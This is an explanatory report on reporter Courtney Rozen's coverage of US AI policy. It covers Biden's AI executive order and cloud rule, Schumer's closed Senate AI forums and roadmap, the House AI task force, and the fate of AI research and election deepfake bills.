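# Courtney Rozen's Coverage of Congress and AI Legislation

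## Rozen's beats and her signed Bloomberg stories on AI

Courtney Rozen is a Washington journalist who has covered US technology policy for Reuters since February 2026. Before that, she spent four years covering the Biden White House for Bloomberg Government, a subscription news and data service on US federal policy. During that time, Washington made its first serious attempt to regulate artificial intelligence. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, President Joe Biden and Senate leaders each began work on rules in 2023. Biden secured pledges from companies and issued an executive order. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, wanted his colleagues to learn the subject before they drafted bills, so he set up nine closed meetings with outside experts, called the AI Insight Forums.

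Rozen's signed AI stories from that time cover Biden's actions on AI. They still bear on Congress because Biden was acting alone, and lawmakers had yet to pass a law on AI. A byline is the only reliable evidence that she reported a story, and it takes some checking because other outlets widely reprint Bloomberg's stories and often drop the reporters' names.

### A White House reporter at Bloomberg Government

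Rozen earned a bachelor's degree in broadcast journalism and a master's in journalism and public affairs at American University, where she also edited the student newspaper. She joined Bloomberg Government in 2019 to cover transportation. A staff note there listed her beat as the Department of Transportation and transportation policy on Capitol Hill, so she had reported on Congress before, but on a subject other than AI. *Reporter Rozen to cover White House for Bloomberg Industry Group* (Ahmed, 2020) announced at the end of October 2020 that she would start covering the White House within weeks.

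She stayed there until December 2024. Roush (2024) lists the highlights of those four years in *Bloomberg Law taps Rozen to cover government workforce and efficiency*: scoops on a Justice Department probe into COVID test fraud and on a lottery for Venezuelan migrants, and an investigation into a civil rights watchdog that had failed women harmed by doctors. The list does not include AI, which was one of dozens of subjects on a beat covering the president's actions.

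Rozen wrote about the federal workforce at Bloomberg Law, a sister service for lawyers. Reuters hired her in June 2025 to cover government efficiency (Roush, 2025, *Reuters hires Rozen to cover government efficiency*). Eight months later it moved her to technology policy, and AI became a regular part of her job for the first time. Her subjects there are social media regulation, AI policy and children's safety online, with a special interest in how the industry deals with the Trump administration and the states (Roush, 2026, *Reuters taps Rozen to cover tech policy*).

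Bloomberg L.P. launched Bloomberg Government in January 2011 for policymakers, lobbyists, business leaders and other media, according to The Washington Times' *Bloomberg Government*. Subscribers get news along with the custom alerts, legislative tracking and directories of Congress offered on the company's sales page, *Stay ahead of every policy development*. Many of them pay to learn early what a new rule will cost them, which probably explains why the service's AI stories focus on duties, deadlines and company reactions.

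Washington newsrooms usually assign the White House and Congress to different reporters. White House reporters work through presidential aides, agency officials and the executives who come to the president's events, while congressional reporters wait outside committee rooms and talk to members and their staff. Bloomberg's AI coverage followed this split. Rozen reported on Biden's AI order, which he signed on October 30, 2023. Three days later, Bloomberg Law's *Workers Must Have Voice in AI, Schumer Says* (2023), an edition of the Hill Tech Brief, covered a Senate forum with business and labor leaders. Rozen's colleague Oma Seddiq signed Bloomberg Government stories on the forums.

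### The pledges that came before the order

Fortune (2023) defined an executive order as a directive from the president that the government can enforce as law. Biden's AI order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens by invoking the authority that "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" give the president. A president can tell federal agencies how to behave and use powers that Congress granted in earlier statutes, but cannot create new powers or appropriate money. A statute needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Statutes are therefore slow to pass and just as slow to undo, while the next president can cancel an executive order quickly.

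Biden began with voluntary commitments from AI companies. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI) announced at the White House that they would test new systems internally and externally before release, let outside teams probe for security flaws and bias, share information with governments and researchers, and report vulnerabilities. They also promised watermarks, hidden marks that help people identify AI-generated images and video.

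Justin Sink and Anna Edgerton, not Rozen, signed Bloomberg's two main stories on the event. In Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push* (2023), they pointed out that companies had to report risks but did not have to eliminate them, that no particular outside expert had to approve a release, and that the watermarking system did not yet exist. White House Chief of Staff Jeff Zients told Bloomberg that the companies "can't grade their own homework here," but they largely could, because there were few means of enforcement beyond public opinion.

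Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and Adobe, signed up that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The byline on Bloomberg's story about this second group, *IBM, Palantir to Join AI Safeguards as Biden Effort Expands*, is unconfirmed, so the story cannot be credited to Rozen.

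### The executive order of October 2023

Rozen's first confirmed AI story in this period is *Biden Signs Sweeping Executive Order Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rozen and Gardner, 2023), which she wrote with Akayla Gardner. Insurance Journal, a trade publication that carries Bloomberg stories, credits both reporters, and its sister title Claims Journal (2023) reprinted the text.

Under the most important requirement, developers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would have to test powerful models for safety and give the government the results before releasing the models to the public. The aim was to vet technology that might endanger national security, the economy, or health and safety. A senior administration official told the reporters that the rule would probably apply only to future systems, not to those already on the market.

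Most of the rest was work for federal agencies:

- The Commerce Department was to help develop standards for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, and other measures against confusion over what is authentic.
- The Justice Department was to set out best practices for investigating and prosecuting civil rights violations that involve AI, including in criminal justice. It had already warned in a January filing that companies selling tenant-screening algorithms are liable under the Fair Housing Act if they discriminate against Black applicants.
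- Biden also called for guidance against algorithmic bias in housing, government benefits programs and federal contracting.
- Immigration officials were to ease visa requirements for foreign specialists who want to work at American AI companies.

Rozen and Gardner wrote that the testing rule drew on the government's position as a top customer of big technology companies. An earlier Bloomberg report on a leaked 111-page draft said the same, and the South China Morning Post reprinted it as *Biden to sign executive order requiring companies building powerful AI models* without naming a reporter. Semafor's *Biden to sign sweeping artificial intelligence order* instead cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The difference matters because a customer can set terms only for firms that want its business, whereas the Act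 let Biden compel developers whether or not they sold anything to the government. Semafor and Fortune also described the rule more narrowly than Rozen and Gardner did, as a duty to share test results. Officials could not block a release because of its test results under any of these accounts.

The people Rozen and Gardner quote by name work in business. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the order "another critical step forward," and IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the message that government AI would be responsible. Both companies had signed the voluntary commitments, and all 15 signatories were due at the ceremony. Only Jordan Burris of the identity-verification company Socure, who had worked on an earlier AI order under Trump, was cautious. He warned of "incredible complexity" in the follow-up and said agencies would need resources and training to carry out the order.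 The story quotes no member of Congress and no critic of the order from outside industry.

Near the end of the story, Rozen and Gardner wrote that lawmakers might go further than the order and that Biden had asked them to pass privacy legislation. The administration official conceded that Biden did not yet have a position on comprehensive AI regulation. Schumer wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion on AI research and development in the coming years. Federal AI funding in fiscal 2023 was $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg Government figures cited in the story. Lawmakers were still holding briefings before drafting any legislation. They had met with people including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr.

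Burris had worried about execution, but the order's legal form turned out to be a bigger problem. In January 2024, Fox News reported, the White House announced that developers of the most powerful systems now had to send safety test results to the Commerce Department. In March, the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to appoint chief AI officers and to have safeguards in place by December 1 wherever their use of AI could affect people's rights or safety. *Chief AI Officers, Bias Testing Are Now Required for US Federal Agencies* (2024), an unsigned Bloomberg story published by ITPro Today, noted that agencies could obtain waivers if they published a justification. By the order's first anniversary, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had finished more than a hundred tasks on schedule. That is the administration's own count,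 and the completed tasks may or may not have made any system safer.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order less than three months later, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House that March in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). He needed no vote in Congress for the revocation or for a second order that January, published in the Federal Register (2025), which directed three senior advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order.

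By May 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), Trump's White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new AI models. New systems could find cybersecurity flaws extraordinarily quickly, and Anthropic had withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public over safety concerns.

### The cloud proposal of January 2024

Rozen's second confirmed story is about a rule that grew partly out of Biden's order. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialized chips, which companies can buy or rent through a cloud service. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in October 2023 it extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies operating in more than 40 other countries, but companies could still get around the controls by renting.

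In *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate*, Rozen and Hawkins (2024) described the Commerce Department's plan on January 29, the day it was scheduled for release. Cloud providers would have to reveal their foreign customers' names and IP addresses, set a budget for collecting those details, and report suspicious activity. The reporters compared these requirements to the "know-your-customer" rules under which banks must verify who their clients are. Providers would bear the burden of collecting, storing and analyzing the data, which the U.S. government could then use to cut Chinese firms off from American data centers.

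Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had previewed the idea the Friday before at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers* notes that she named no countries or companies. Rozen and MacKenzie Hawkins wrote that the effort would probably focus on firms from China, a reasonable reading given the chip controls. They also reported the industry's objection that foreign customers can switch to a non-American provider if allied governments impose nothing similar. Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not immediately respond to their requests for comment, which were sent outside normal US hours.

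Commerce said it might exempt the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud providers from the identification rules, and promised to clarify whether the rules covered them at all. The public could comment until April 29, 2024.

Biden left office before Commerce had issued a final version of the proposed rule. Trump's review of actions taken under the revoked order then covered the part about AI training. The revocation removed only some of the proposal's basis, because the customer-identification part came from an order Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended. Rozen and Hawkins's story does not mention Congress. The executive branch handled the whole measure, from the president's instruction to the draft rule.

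### Congress from the White House beat

In March 2023, Rozen and Katrina Manson also wrote about another White House initiative, Biden's plan to hold software makers responsible for hacks. No story with Rozen's byline from 2023 or 2024 has turned up on Schumer's AI plans, the forums, the May 2024 policy roadmap that followed them, the House's AI task force or any AI bill, though much of Bloomberg's archive is behind a paywall.

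White House coverage shows that Biden wanted AI legislation but made few specific requests of lawmakers. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) quotes him saying at the July 2023 event that AI would "require some new laws, regulations and oversight." Zients wanted stricter rules and dedicated money for regulators, neither of which an order can supply. Three months later, the only concrete request was for privacy legislation. Biden had no position on comprehensive regulation, which gave his party in Congress little to rally behind. That may be part of the reason the legislation was slow, though nobody quoted in these stories makes this connection.

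On the day Biden signed the order, Schumer hoped to have AI legislation ready within months, according to BusinessLIVE's *Joe Biden signs executive order aimed at curbing AI risks* (2023). Five months later, Bloomberg's story on the agency rules described broader regulation as stalled in Congress and gave that as the reason Biden had turned to the government's buying power.

A White House reporter's sources can say little more than that legislation has "stalled." Presidential aides can say that no bill has arrived, but they are poorly placed to say which senators objected to which clause, what a committee chair wanted in return for a vote, or whether the two parties had ever been close. Rozen and Gardner could name four of the executives and investors who attended the closed-door meetings, but it fell to reporters who covered the Capitol to report what the senators took from those meetings.

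## The Senate's closed AI forums and the roadmap of May 2024

Oma Seddiq wrote two of Bloomberg Government's stories on the Senate's AI work in September 2023, one on how the senators behind the forums came together and the other on the first forum. The earlier story, *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, also ran on September 7 in Bloomberg Law as *AI’s Threats and Promises Are Rare Unifying Issue in US Senate* (2023).

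Schumer promised bipartisan AI legislation in April 2023, Seddiq reported. On May 16, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee under oath that Congress should regulate the technology. Schumer knew Altman would ask for this and had already recruited three partners: Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four first met in Schumer's office the day after Altman testified, and they met almost weekly after that.

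Schumer hoped to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American semiconductor manufacturing. Young had been his main Republican negotiator on that law. Rounds brought experience in military cybersecurity. Heinrich, an engineer, had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which had since promoted 15 bipartisan bills that became law. Those laws dealt with the government's own use of AI, with research, and with the study of deepfakes as a security threat. Regulating private companies was harder. Congress had also worked on semiconductors for years before it passed CHIPS, while Young told Seddiq that AI "hit most of us like a big bang."

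Seddiq's story is optimistic about the group, partly because of her sources. Apart from the senators, nearly everyone she quotes by name had worked with one of them or represented technology companies.

### Schumer's SAFE Innovation framework

Schumer presented his plan on June 21, 2023, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the transcript from CSIS (2023), he calls innovation the "North Star" of AI policy and argues that people will reject AI if they think it unsafe. He therefore attached four conditions, whose initials spell SAFE:

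- Security meant keeping AI out of the hands of hostile states and criminals, and also protecting workers from losing their livelihoods.
- Accountability covered companies that use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or discriminate in hiring, as well as the rights of artists and inventors.
- Foundations meant democratic ones, above all elections. Schumer feared that campaigns would use convincing fake footage of candidates as early as 2024.
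- Explainability meant that a user should be able to learn, in simple terms, why a system gave one answer and not another.

He thought explainability might be the hardest issue, because even experts often cannot say why a system produces a given answer. He wanted to require companies to make their systems explainable without forcing them to reveal their algorithms. This was about the closest he came to proposing a specific rule. Much of the rest consisted of questions, such as how much Washington should use spending or the tax code to encourage AI.

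In the second half of the speech, Schumer proposed to put developers, critics, union leaders and security experts around one table. At an ordinary hearing, senators take turns asking questions for five minutes each, often on unrelated points, and Schumer said AI would have changed by the time Congress acted. Committees would still write the bills. He promised to work hard on "comprehensive legislation" but warned that success was not guaranteed.

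### Nine meetings on six days

The working group held the forums between September and December, after three briefings for senators that summer. The numbers below come from the guest lists that the senators later published, but the first forum's 22 excludes nine other people on its list, who were apparently deputies standing in for their bosses.

| Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|
| September 13 | Inaugural forum | 22 |
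| October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
| November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| November 29 | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 |
| December 6 | AI risks, including "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| December 6 | National security | 21 |

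These add up to 165, the total given by Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, a Fortune newsletter on the series.

Shortly before the first forum, Seddiq's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* reported that the senators had scheduled two three-hour sessions of guided questions and answers. Schumer would moderate the morning session with all 22 participants, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman. Rounds would moderate the afternoon session, when some executives would send deputies. *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others*, by the Associated Press reporters Jalonick and O'Brien (2023), reported that at the forum itself, each guest spoke for three minutes on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion.

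The other senators could only listen. More than 65 came, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which the website Tech Policy Press kept throughout the series. The later forums were shorter and drew fewer senators. The fourth gave 16 guests two hours, and Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, told Miller that she had no time to raise her hand again about discrimination in banking. Miller lists only two senators besides the hosts at the forum on AI risks. Aides may have partly made up for the low attendance. Mike Capps, who runs the software company Howso, told Lazzaro he saw around 80 of them taking notes at the seventh forum.

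The press and public could not attend the forums. Capps thought this improved the discussion, because nobody was performing for television and the senators who came wanted to learn. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to go to what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and wanted the executives to testify in public.

### The complaint about balance

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to the guest list as well as the closed doors. Two days before the first forum, she told reporters that it let the industry lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them." Heinrich replied that the senators would keep listening to a range of perspectives, and Schumer promised on the Senate floor that the series would be balanced. One of the guests, Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, wrote that the list might not be the most representative.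 More than 70 artists who use generative AI had written to Schumer because none of them was invited, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023).

Warren's charge was not literally true. Three union presidents and the heads of two civil rights organizations attended, as did Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies algorithmic bias. Raji told the Associated Press that the organizers had taken care to balance the conversation, "or as balanced as it could be." But Miller says around sixty percent of the guests came from high-profile technology companies.

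Her count for the first six forums is more favorable to Schumer. Of 108 guests, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Industry's share was about 41 percent, or little more than a third excluding the first forum. However, "civil society" here includes think tanks such as the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as unions and civil rights groups, so its members did not all want tighter rules.

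The last forum leaned toward industry again, and Miller found it perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Its 21 guests included two civil liberties groups and one union, but most came from technology and defense. At least four people attended two forums: former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

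A headcount also doesn't show who dominated the conversation. Several people told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, whose company Clearview AI sells facial recognition to the police, got a notable share of the time at the fourth forum. By headcount alone, Schumer kept his promise in the middle of the series but broke it at the last forum and at the first, which was the one most senators saw.

### What came out of the room

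Reporters had to rely on what senators said outside the meetings and what guests were willing to tell them. After the first forum, Schumer said he had asked everyone whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone had raised a hand. His remarks are in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight*. Jalonick and O'Brien attributed the account to Schumer because they had not seen the show of hands themselves. None of the guests they quoted disputed it.

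The question was easy to agree on because guests could raise their hands whether or not they supported licensing. Some companies wanted the government to license powerful AI systems, while Arvind Krishna of IBM told the room he opposed licenses. The guests also disagreed about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing ones.

Eight months later, the senators published their own summaries of the forums in an appendix to the roadmap. According to the summaries, the guests agreed that government should foster AI innovation "while establishing appropriate guardrails." In September the question had been only about regulation, but this answer put innovation first. Schumer had also attributed the $32 billion for research to "one person" in the room in September, whereas according to the summary of the second forum, every guest agreed to spending on that scale.

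The summary of the national security forum leaves out dissent that guests described to Miller. According to the senators, participants agreed that staying ahead of rival countries would take "robust investments." Matthew Biggs, president of a union of professional and technical workers, told Miller he had objected when companies asked the government to invest heavily in AI, and had called for strict oversight of the money. The summary also omits the position of Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who wanted Congress to pass enforceable safeguards for national security uses.

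At the eighth forum, Schumer gave each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)," the probability that highly capable AI leads to catastrophe. The senators recorded only that levels of concern varied substantially. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that those who answered zero were almost exactly the people with money at stake. Russell has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so he was not a neutral witness, but the public knows about this pattern only from his account.

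Schumer's office also published written statements from the guests, forum by forum. *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists all 21 guests at the last forum, but *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* omits the economist Tyler Cowen, who attended. The statements are reliable evidence of what a guest wanted Congress to do. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about grandiose claims. Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, asked for a comprehensive privacy law. But guests prepared their statements in advance, so the statements cannot show what anyone said in the room or which arguments changed a senator's mind.

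Comments at the door were even more selective. After the workforce forum, Bloomberg Law reported that Rounds hoped AI would reduce burnout and let nurses spend more time with patients. Bonnie Castillo, who leads the union National Nurses United, attended the same forum. Miller quotes her posts on X, in which she accused hospitals of using AI to deskill and automate nurses' work.

By December, the senators were ready to hand the work over to the committees. Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Young said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government.

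### The roadmap

The four senators released their report on May 15, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI ‘Roadmap’ Calls For Action on Key Bipartisan Bills, Policies* (2024) described it as a plan to kick-start legislation. That story's byline is unconfirmed.

The most specific proposal in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap was for the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation as soon as possible, a level the senators took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. That is twenty times federal AI funding in fiscal 2023, although the two figures may not cover the same programs. The money would pay for research across agencies, chip design, prize competitions, a shared computing resource for researchers, and AI testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The senators also supported defense spending on AI but gave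 no figure.

The senators were much less definite about rules. They encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and to hold back any that fall short of industry standards. Biden's executive order already made some developers report their test results. The senators asked committees to work out when the law should require testing before release. They preferred to base rules on what a system can do rather than on its size or the computing power behind it.

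The senators asked committees to consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards for holding developers, companies that deploy AI, and users responsible for harm. They were firmer on privacy, supporting a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listing what it should cover, including limits on data collection and rules for data brokers, but they did not endorse a particular bill. For elections, they encouraged watermarks and other ways to trace AI-generated material, and asked companies to put protections against false content in place before the November vote.

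The roadmap also covered long-term risk. The senators asked committees to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with broad, human-level abilities, and to assess how likely it was and how dangerous it would be. They also wanted a way to decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, as it does with nuclear weapons information.

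The roadmap cites six bills by number, for research funding, prize competitions, small-business loans, job statistics and a study of gaps in financial regulation. None of these proposals would impose a new duty on an AI developer. On most of the hard questions, the senators asked committees to "consider," "explore" or "review." They explained that AI does not fit within any single committee's jurisdiction and that they meant to complement the committees' work. This approach was consistent with Schumer's 2023 speech, but after nine forums the committees still had to decide who would be regulated, by whom and with what penalties.

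### The critics and the case for separate bills

Most advocacy groups were disappointed. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their statements, several of them from people who had attended the forums. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, wrote that a closed process had removed corporate accountability and the protection of fundamental rights. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix, which is correct if "biased" is included. Cody Venzke of the ACLU singled out the senators' acknowledgment that "some have concerns" about discriminatory effects, although researchers had documented such effects in hiring and tenant screening.

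Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law went further and called the roadmap "completely devoid" of substantive recommendations on civil rights, which is too strong. The senators wrote that AI should not violate antidiscrimination laws, that regulators must be able to get the information they need to enforce those laws, and that committees should draft language to close any gaps. They also allowed for testing and transparency requirements on high-risk uses, case by case. They did not propose the new ban on algorithmic discrimination, with mandatory testing for bias, that Hewitt's group wanted.

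Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic." They warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that already own AI infrastructure. The roadmap set a precise spending target but left the rules vague, and IBM praised it, which supports the charge that it favored industry. However, the shared computing resource would help researchers outside the big companies, and technology firms had little reason to want classified models or new export controls. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, criticized those ideas as a response to "overhyped" risks. There is clearer evidence of delay than of a plan to stall. Almost eleven months passed between Schumer's speech and the roadmap, leaving less than six months before the election.

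On May 20, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 52 other organizations and advocates published a reply, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*. According to EPIC's summary (2024), they argued that a decade of research on AI's harms had already moved the debate well beyond Schumer's starting point.

Schumer defended the roadmap as a practical way to get something passed. He told reporters that he would move individual bills as they gained momentum rather than hold them back for one large package, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group releases sweeping AI report* (2024). *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reported that he had given election rules as an example of an area that was almost ready at an AI conference earlier that month. At the press conference covered by Michigan Public (2024), he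 said that Congress "can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today."

This was a retreat from the comprehensive legislation he had promised in 2023 to work for, though Young had told Seddiq even then that the work should be "an ongoing effort." There was a good argument for retreating, since in a divided Congress a dispute over liability could sink a package that also contained research money both parties supported. But once research funding can pass alone, its supporters have less reason to compromise on testing or liability. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had attended the second forum, welcomed the committees' work but called it "slow and diffuse." She said the real test was whether the four senators would now help to pass the guardrails.

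A week before the release, Young said he did not expect a big regulatory bill "in the really near term," according to The Washington Times (2024). Even small bills would need to pass the Republican-controlled House, and Schumer said he planned to meet Speaker Mike Johnson to start working together.

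## The House task force and what became of the AI bills

Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had already appointed 24 members to a bipartisan AI task force in February 2024. Two Californians, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. The task force was asked to explore how the country could keep its lead in AI "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate," according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

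The task force held hearings and roundtables and published its report on December 17, 2024, with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Bloomberg Government's *AI Innovation, Guardrails Outlined in Bipartisan House Roadmap* (2024), whose byline is unconfirmed, gave the combined total as more than 150.

The members wanted Congress to ask first whether AI had created a new problem or only a new version of one that existing law covers. They preferred to regulate sector by sector and in small steps. The agency that approves medical devices would also handle AI in those devices, and bank regulators would handle AI in lending. These agencies know their industries, and a badly written rule would harm only one industry. The weakness is that people use the same general-purpose model in every sector, and no sector's regulator is responsible for testing the model itself before release,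 a gap Biden had tried to fill with his order.

The report came too late for the Congress that commissioned it. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported that only a few legislative days remained and that Obernolte did not know whether the task force would continue. Several AI bills had already been waiting for months.

### Two bills on research and testing

The CREATE AI Act would give researchers and students access to computing power and data that few universities can afford. The National Science Foundation started a pilot of this service, the National AI Research Resource, in early 2024. The bill would establish the service in law, so a president could not end it by canceling an order. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the House version in 2023, and Heinrich led the Senate version. Committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024,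 but neither chamber voted on it.

After Eshoo retired, Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the bill in March 2025. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) described it as similar to the earlier bill, with one new section. The bill gained 35 sponsors, 26 of them Democrats, and stayed in the House Science Committee for 15 months before the committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026. That vote is the last action listed in LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Obernolte told his colleagues that without shared computing, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies."

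Heinrich, Young and Rounds, three of the four senators behind the roadmap, reintroduced the Senate version in April 2026 with Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. The bill had no recorded opposition in committee but still had not received a floor vote nearly three years after it was first introduced.

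The Future of AI Innovation Act had a more determined opponent. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced it with Young in 2024. The bill would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test AI models and develop voluntary standards. Industry supported the bill.

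Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, saw the bill as an extension of Biden's regulatory approach. Axios (2024) reported that he proposed replacing its whole text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar. No other senator supported his amendment, and the committee approved the bill. Cruz and a few other Republicans could still keep it and other AI measures out of must-pass bills, which were the measures' best route into law.

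Young offered to "call it something else" if that would help. In 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill, using the institute's new name, on February 26, 2026. According to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, the center would promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories. U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the other two sponsors as Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chairs. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), shows no progress since.

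The House has moved further on the same idea. The Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act and, on the same day, voted unanimously for Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law. That bill would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, twice what Congress gave the center for 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center would need. Even $100 million is a tiny fraction of the $32 billion a year in the roadmap.

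### The three election bills

Hours after Schumer released the roadmap in May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee voted on three bills from its chair, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Each had at least one Republican co-sponsor:

- The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated audio and video of federal candidates, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. Candidates could have sued over violations. Klobuchar's co-sponsors included the Republicans Josh Hawley and Susan Collins and the Democrats Chris Coons and Michael Bennet.
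- The AI Transparency in Elections Act, which she wrote with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would have required a disclaimer on political ads that AI had substantially generated. Cropping or color editing would not have counted.
- The Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, with Collins, would have required the federal Election Assistance Commission to advise election offices on the risks of AI.

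The committee approved the third bill 11–0 and the other two 9–2, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. No Republican voted for either of the other two. Several absent Republicans voted no by proxy, but the official tally doesn't include proxy votes, as *With GOP opposed, U.S. Senate panel advances bills to combat AI* explained.

Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, argued that the two bills could "tamper" with a well-developed body of law on false ads, according to The Hill's *Election-related AI bills test bipartisan support for regulation* (2024). Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, told her colleagues that the bills covered speech "that goes beyond deepfakes" and took over a matter that belonged to the states (Roll Call, 2024).

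Klobuchar took both bills to the Senate floor on July 31 and asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Schumer could have scheduled ordinary votes, but he would probably have needed 60 senators to end debate, and he had only 51 in his caucus. In the Congressional Record (2024), Fischer objects that the deepfake ban would prohibit political ads containing AI-generated audio or visuals. That overstates the reach of the bill, which was limited to materially deceptive content. Her argument that vague terms would discourage lawful speech was stronger, since campaigns and broadcasters would have to guess what a court would find deceptive.

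The disclaimer bill was easier to defend because, as Klobuchar pointed out, the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure laws. Fischer still objected, comparing it to two failed Democratic campaign-finance bills and saying it would place new burdens on speech, according to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024). Klobuchar tried again on September 24, when 19 states had passed laws on AI in elections. In that speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she said the deepfake ban had met no "serious pushback" and, a few minutes later, that Republicans had blocked it.

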